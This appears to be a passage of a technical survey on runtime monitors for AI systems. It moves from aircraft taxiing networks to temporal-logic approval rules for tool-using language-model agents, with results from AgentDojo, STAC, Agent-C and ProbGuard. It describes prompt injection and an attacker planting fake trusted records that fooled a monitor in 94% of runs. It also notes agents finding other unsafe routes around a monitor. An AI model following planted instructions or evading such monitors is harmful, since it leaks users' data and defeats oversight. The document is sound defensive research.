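The time-of-day rule came from the unexpected finding that the network's performance depended on the hour. The designers had trained it only on images from 09:00. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that degraded performance. A monitor can guard against this using only a clock. The rule permits operation until 14:30, which looks generous, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 14:00 and the 2022 study found it satisfactory only until about 13:00. The rule would also stop the aircraft on a cloudy afternoon, when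 there is no shadow.

Dirt on the lens was harmless in most positions but dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel. A rule against any dirt would have caused many needless stops. The first network performed better overall, while the second was less sensitive to dirt, so switching between them makes sense. The networks also differed in their errors on the two sides of the centreline, so He and Schumann wrote further switching rules.

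The width of the runway, rather than SYSAI's analysis, has to determine how far the aircraft may stray from the centreline. The analysis can then estimate how often the system will keep to that limit. Almost no simulated runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet, but He et al. point out that a large limit also allows the aircraft to veer off the runway.

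Good statistics don't protect against mistakes in the formula either. To detect large heading errors that last more than 10 seconds, He and colleagues write

G((|he| > 10°) U[0, 9] (|he| ≤ 8°))

where he is the heading error. Read strictly, this fails as soon as the error is 9 degrees, because neither condition is then true. The formula G(|he| > 10° → F[0, 9] (|he| ≤ 8°)) comes closer to the stated purpose.

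Several rules also depend on the network's own estimates. If the network places a drifting aircraft on the centreline, the rule against staying too far to the right is still satisfied. He and Schumann add a navigation source such as GPS, but do not treat its readings as verified. The two studies report what SYSAI found about the networks, but not how many failures the finished monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised. They are therefore better evidence for this way of finding limits than for the monitor.

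## Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent writes text and calls tools, so its trace is a sequence of events with few measurements. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, define the trace as the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' results. A banking assistant's trace might contain a request to pay an invoice, a search of the inbox, a list of past transactions and a transfer of 400 euros. A rule can set a limit on the amount, as it can on a speed, but not on the account number, because one wrong digit misdirects a payment as much as several do.

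A rule about payments also has to cover payees whom nobody knew about when they wrote the rule. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), the language that MonPoly evaluates, has variables for this purpose:

G ∀p (pay(p) → O approved(p))

Here ∀p means "for every payee p", and O means "at some moment up to now". The agent may pay someone only if the user has already approved a payment to that person. With O[0,24], only approvals from the last 24 hours count.

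STL suits such rules badly. Its predicates compare numbers with limits, and its robustness gives no useful margin for a true-or-false event such as an approval. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines a safety property of an agent's plan as a formula in LTL, CTL or PCTL, which adds probabilities to CTL. All three build formulas from true-or-false statements about actions and states. STL is used mostly for agents that move through the physical world, where speeds and distances are available. For example, *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026) uses STL for traffic laws for a car but not for a household assistant.

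### When a classifier decides whether a predicate is true

Checking the predicate "speed is below 1.4 m/s" takes one sensor reading. To check "the user approved this payment", a classifier or a second language model has to interpret a message such as "fine, but check with Anna first", and its error rate limits how reliable the rule can be.

Suppose a classifier reads every user message and wrongly finds an approval in 1% of them. If a conversation has 20 messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A single approval satisfies the operator O, so the monitor would allow 18% of unapproved payments attempted at the end of such conversations. A better formula can't fix the classifier's errors. If the classifier misses a real approval, the monitor blocks a legitimate payment until the user repeats the approval.

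Kekatos and colleagues ran into this problem with a much simpler classifier, a list of keywords that assigned tools to categories. The keyword "ack" was meant to find tools for acknowledging a request, but it also matched "slack" in the names of tools that add or remove users on the messaging service Slack. The program counted 595 calls to these tools as approvals, and each one kept every rule from firing for the rest of that run. After they fixed this and a similar error, the rules detected 63.9% of successful Slack attacks, up from 40.3%.

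A language model can also check an agent's actions against the whole policy at once. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* with DynaGuard, a model trained to check whether an agent follows a written policy. The agent, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, handled simulated customer requests for an online shop, and DynaGuard could reject its tool calls. The agent still violated the policy in 23% of tasks, so DynaGuard let through many bad calls. It also blocked many good ones, since the share of tasks the agent completed within the policy fell from 25.5% without DynaGuard to 9.6% with it.

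The best remedy is to avoid the classifier where possible. If the user approves a payment by pressing a button that shows the payee and the amount, the monitor gets an exact record of the approval, although the record doesn't show whether the user read those details.

### From a leaked record to a rule

One example is an office assistant that can search a company's records and send email. The loss is that a confidential record reaches an outsider. The hazard is that a message with confidential content is on its way to someone who has no right to see it.

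In the control structure, the user gives instructions to the agent, the agent gives commands to the tools, and the tools return results as feedback. But a result can be an email from a stranger, and the agent may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Feedback can therefore act as a command, which rarely happens when the feedback comes from a distance sensor.

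The most important unsafe control action is a command given when it should not be: the agent sends a message to an outsider after reading a confidential record, without the user's approval for that record and that recipient. Timing matters too, because an approval from last month may no longer reflect what the user wants. The corresponding rule is

G ∀r,d ((send(r) ∧ outside(r) ∧ O(read(d) ∧ confidential(d))) → O[0,W] approved(r,d))

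where r is the recipient, d is a record and W is the time for which an approval remains valid. In plain English, if the agent has read a confidential record and then writes to an outsider, the user must have approved sending that record to that person within the last W hours.

The condition about reading tracks the flow of data crudely. It treats anything the agent has read as possibly in the message, so once the agent has read a salary file, even an unrelated email needs approval. A monitor could instead compare the message with the record, but it would miss a summary in different words. Doshi and colleagues, who apply STPA to agents, attach labels to tools and data. With these labels, a monitor can look up whether a record is confidential or a tool sends data outside the company, rather than inferring it from the text.

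| Predicate | How the monitor decides | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| send(r) | Reads the tool call | A file-sharing tool also sends data, but nobody listed it |
| outside(r) | Looks up the address in the staff directory | A former employee is still in the directory |
| confidential(d) | Reads the record's label | Nobody has labelled a new record |
| approved(r,d) | Reads a button press, or asks a classifier | The classifier mistakes a question for consent |

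Errors in the labels, the directory and the classifier compound. Suppose the labels cover 95% of confidential records, the directory identifies 99% of outsiders, and the classifier correctly finds no approval in 82% of the conversations that contain none. If the errors are independent, the monitor stops 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.82, or 77%, of the leaks. With a reliable approval button in place of the classifier, it stops 94%.

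The time limit W depends on how quickly approvals go out of date. Suppose 1% of approvals go out of date each month, because a contract ends or someone adds new material to the record, and the stakeholders accept at most one message in 1,000 that relies on an outdated approval. The chance that an approval is out of date grows by about 0.033 percentage points a day and reaches 0.1% after three days, so W is 72 hours. These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones from its own records.

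If the monitor can detect changes to the record, checking for them is better than setting a fixed time limit. The condition (¬changed(d)) S approved(r,d), where S means "since", cancels an approval as soon as the record changes. Under either rule, one approval can cover any number of messages. To limit each approval to one message, the rule must also require that the agent has sent nothing to that recipient since the approval.

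The formula refers only to the past, so the monitor can evaluate it as soon as the agent proposes the call. The monitor also has more time than one in a car. For example, holding an email for ten minutes while the user decides usually does no harm.

### Testing the rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues used existing records of agents under attack to test rules about approvals, and ran no agents themselves. Some of the records came from GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from the user's request. These covered 6,680 runs under attack and 123 ordinary ones. They also used STAC, which contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

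Five general rules require an agent to get approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a device's settings.

| Records | Harmful runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% of successful attacks | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking tasks only | 97.4% of successful attacks | 79.2% |
| STAC | 71.8% of attacks | No ordinary runs in the records |

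MonPoly, a formally verified version of it and an independently developed monitor all flagged the same 347 attacks in STAC, so software errors in one monitor are unlikely to explain that result. The records are limited, however, because none of the AgentDojo runs and only six of the STAC attacks contain an approval, and neither collection has timestamps.

This changes what the rules test. The general form is

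G(risky → O approved)

If the records never contain an approval, "O approved" is false at every moment, and the rule reduces to G ¬risky, which forbids every risky action. A list of suspicious tool names would produce the same verdicts. This is why the rules flagged so many ordinary banking runs, since a banking assistant's job includes making payments. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls. They also couldn't test any limit on the age of an approval because the records had no timestamps.

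Better software for reading the records would not help much. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve anything along the way. STAC's conversations have several user messages, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data, but those runs have no attacks, so they can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

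The records do contain enough information for some rules about history. One such rule allows a transfer only to a payee who has already appeared in the account's data:

G ∀p (pay(p) → O known(p))

This rule flagged 24% of ordinary banking runs, down from 44% under the general rule on payments, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 ordinary runs, so the drop in false alarms amounts to five runs. But in 700 ordinary banking runs pooled across models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

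The new rule relies on the trace, which an attacker can write into. Kekatos and colleagues planted text that imitated a trusted record, and the monitor then accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. When they changed the rule to accept only answers to lookups the agent itself had made, none of these attacks succeeded, and the rule still detected as many of the original attacks as before. The two versions gave identical results on the unaltered records, so a test without an adversary would not have revealed the weakness. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still evade the monitor.

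Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to demonstrate time limits. One rule allows an agent to export data only if consent is less than 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. It also gave the correct verdict on all 1,400 artificial traces written to test this and six other rules. They point out that this score confirms the operators work as intended but does not measure how many real attacks such rules would catch.

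One proposal is for future test collections to record twelve details of each event, including the time, the source of the data and an identifier for the approval. Even with these details, the rules would miss some dangers. On R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent records, the general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or private information, which no rule about the order of tool calls can detect.

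### Agent-C: checking calls as the model writes them

Kamath and colleagues went further and used rules to control running agents. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call before it takes effect. Developers write the rules with operators such as Before and After. For an online shop, one rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer. The rules can refer to the order of calls, their contents and the current state of the shop's database, but not to elapsed time. Agent-C could therefore require approval before an agent sends a message, but it couldn't make the approval expire after 72 hours unless a developer supplied the approval's age as part of the state.

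When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then determines whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. With open models, Agent-C can restart generation from the beginning of the faulty call. Commercial models don't give it the necessary access, so it has to resend the whole request.

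Kamath and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer. The table shows the shop results for 115 ordinary tasks and 17 in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids.

| Model | Runs within the policy, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the policy | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
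| GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |

The first column covers the ordinary tasks. Agent-C also reached 100% on the adversarial tasks and on a similar set of airline tasks. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

The 100% is what a correct program should score, because Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace within its rules. The 0% for harm follows from the 100%, because they count a run as harmful only if the agent both violated the policy and completed the harmful task. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, since blocking calls could easily have made the agent useless. But part of the increase comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task completed in violation of the policy.

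The guarantee covers only the rules on tool calls. Agent-C does not check the content of the agent's replies, so an agent that has opened an order legitimately can still give the customer false information about it. A more serious gap is that Agent-C cannot verify the customer's consent, which the shop's policy requires before the agent changes an order. Kamath and colleagues represent this requirement with an extra tool called action_confirmed, which records the consent in the trace. If the agent misunderstands the customer and calls this tool, the trace satisfies the rule even though the customer did not consent. The rule therefore relies on the language model as a classifier of consent, and the 100% figure does not measure how often the model misclassifies it.

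Agent-C also can't detect mistakes in its rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from the policy, and an agent based on Qwen3-8B did exactly as well with these as with the handwritten ones. They print both versions of the rule on access to customers' personal details and call both correct. But the handwritten rule requires the details to belong to the customer the agent has identified, while the model's rule, as printed, requires only that the agent has identified some customer. The comparison was unlikely to expose this difference because it used ordinary tasks, where customers have little reason to ask about other people. Dantas and colleagues consider translation into formal language the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language.

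Dantas and colleagues also cite a much less encouraging study on τ-bench. The monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without an error or a safety violation, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Agent-C may have done better because it lets the model try again after a rejection and returns an error message if its attempts run out, but nobody seems to have compared the two systems directly. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence their lowest rating for seven of the nine main claims they assess, usually because each claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that Agent-C reliably enforces rules about the order of calls, but not that doing so makes agents safe in general.

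### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

Agent-C rejects a call only when no continuation could satisfy the rules. Some dangers build up through steps that are each allowed. Wang and Wei give the example of a household robot that puts a pot on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The robot must not stay away for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on, so leaving the kitchen does not in itself break the rule.

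Their system, ProbGuard, learns from recorded runs how likely the agent is to end up in an unsafe state:

1. An expert chooses predicates, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away too long". Each combination of true and false is a state.
2. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. In the stove example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, so the estimated probability is 16.8%.
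3. It adds a small amount to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the recordings doesn't count as impossible.
4. During operation, it calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's instructions and let it reconsider.

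| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. The warning preserved most of the agent's usefulness and reduced unsafe runs by 65%. About one run in seven was still unsafe, because the agent can ignore a warning or respond to it badly. A sensible design might warn the agent first and stop it only if the danger persists.

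Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. They took the traffic laws from existing STL formulas. One law requires the car to stop within 10 seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. The Markov chain has no clock, so they added a countdown that starts when the requirement applies and reaches a violation state if the car has not stopped in time.

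ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven test scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds in advance. The 38.7-second warning came with a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised false alarms on all the safe runs. At 0.3 it raised none, but the warning times then ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless because ProbGuard takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability.

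The probabilities are also uncertain, because Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 recorded runs. They calculated that a formal guarantee that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one would take at least 185 runs for driving. For the household tasks, where they calculated a stronger form of the guarantee, it would take between 530 and about 100,000. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen predicates capture everything relevant about the past. If an agent behaves differently after reading a planted instruction, and no predicate records that it has read one, ProbGuard assigns it the same risk as an agent that hasn't.
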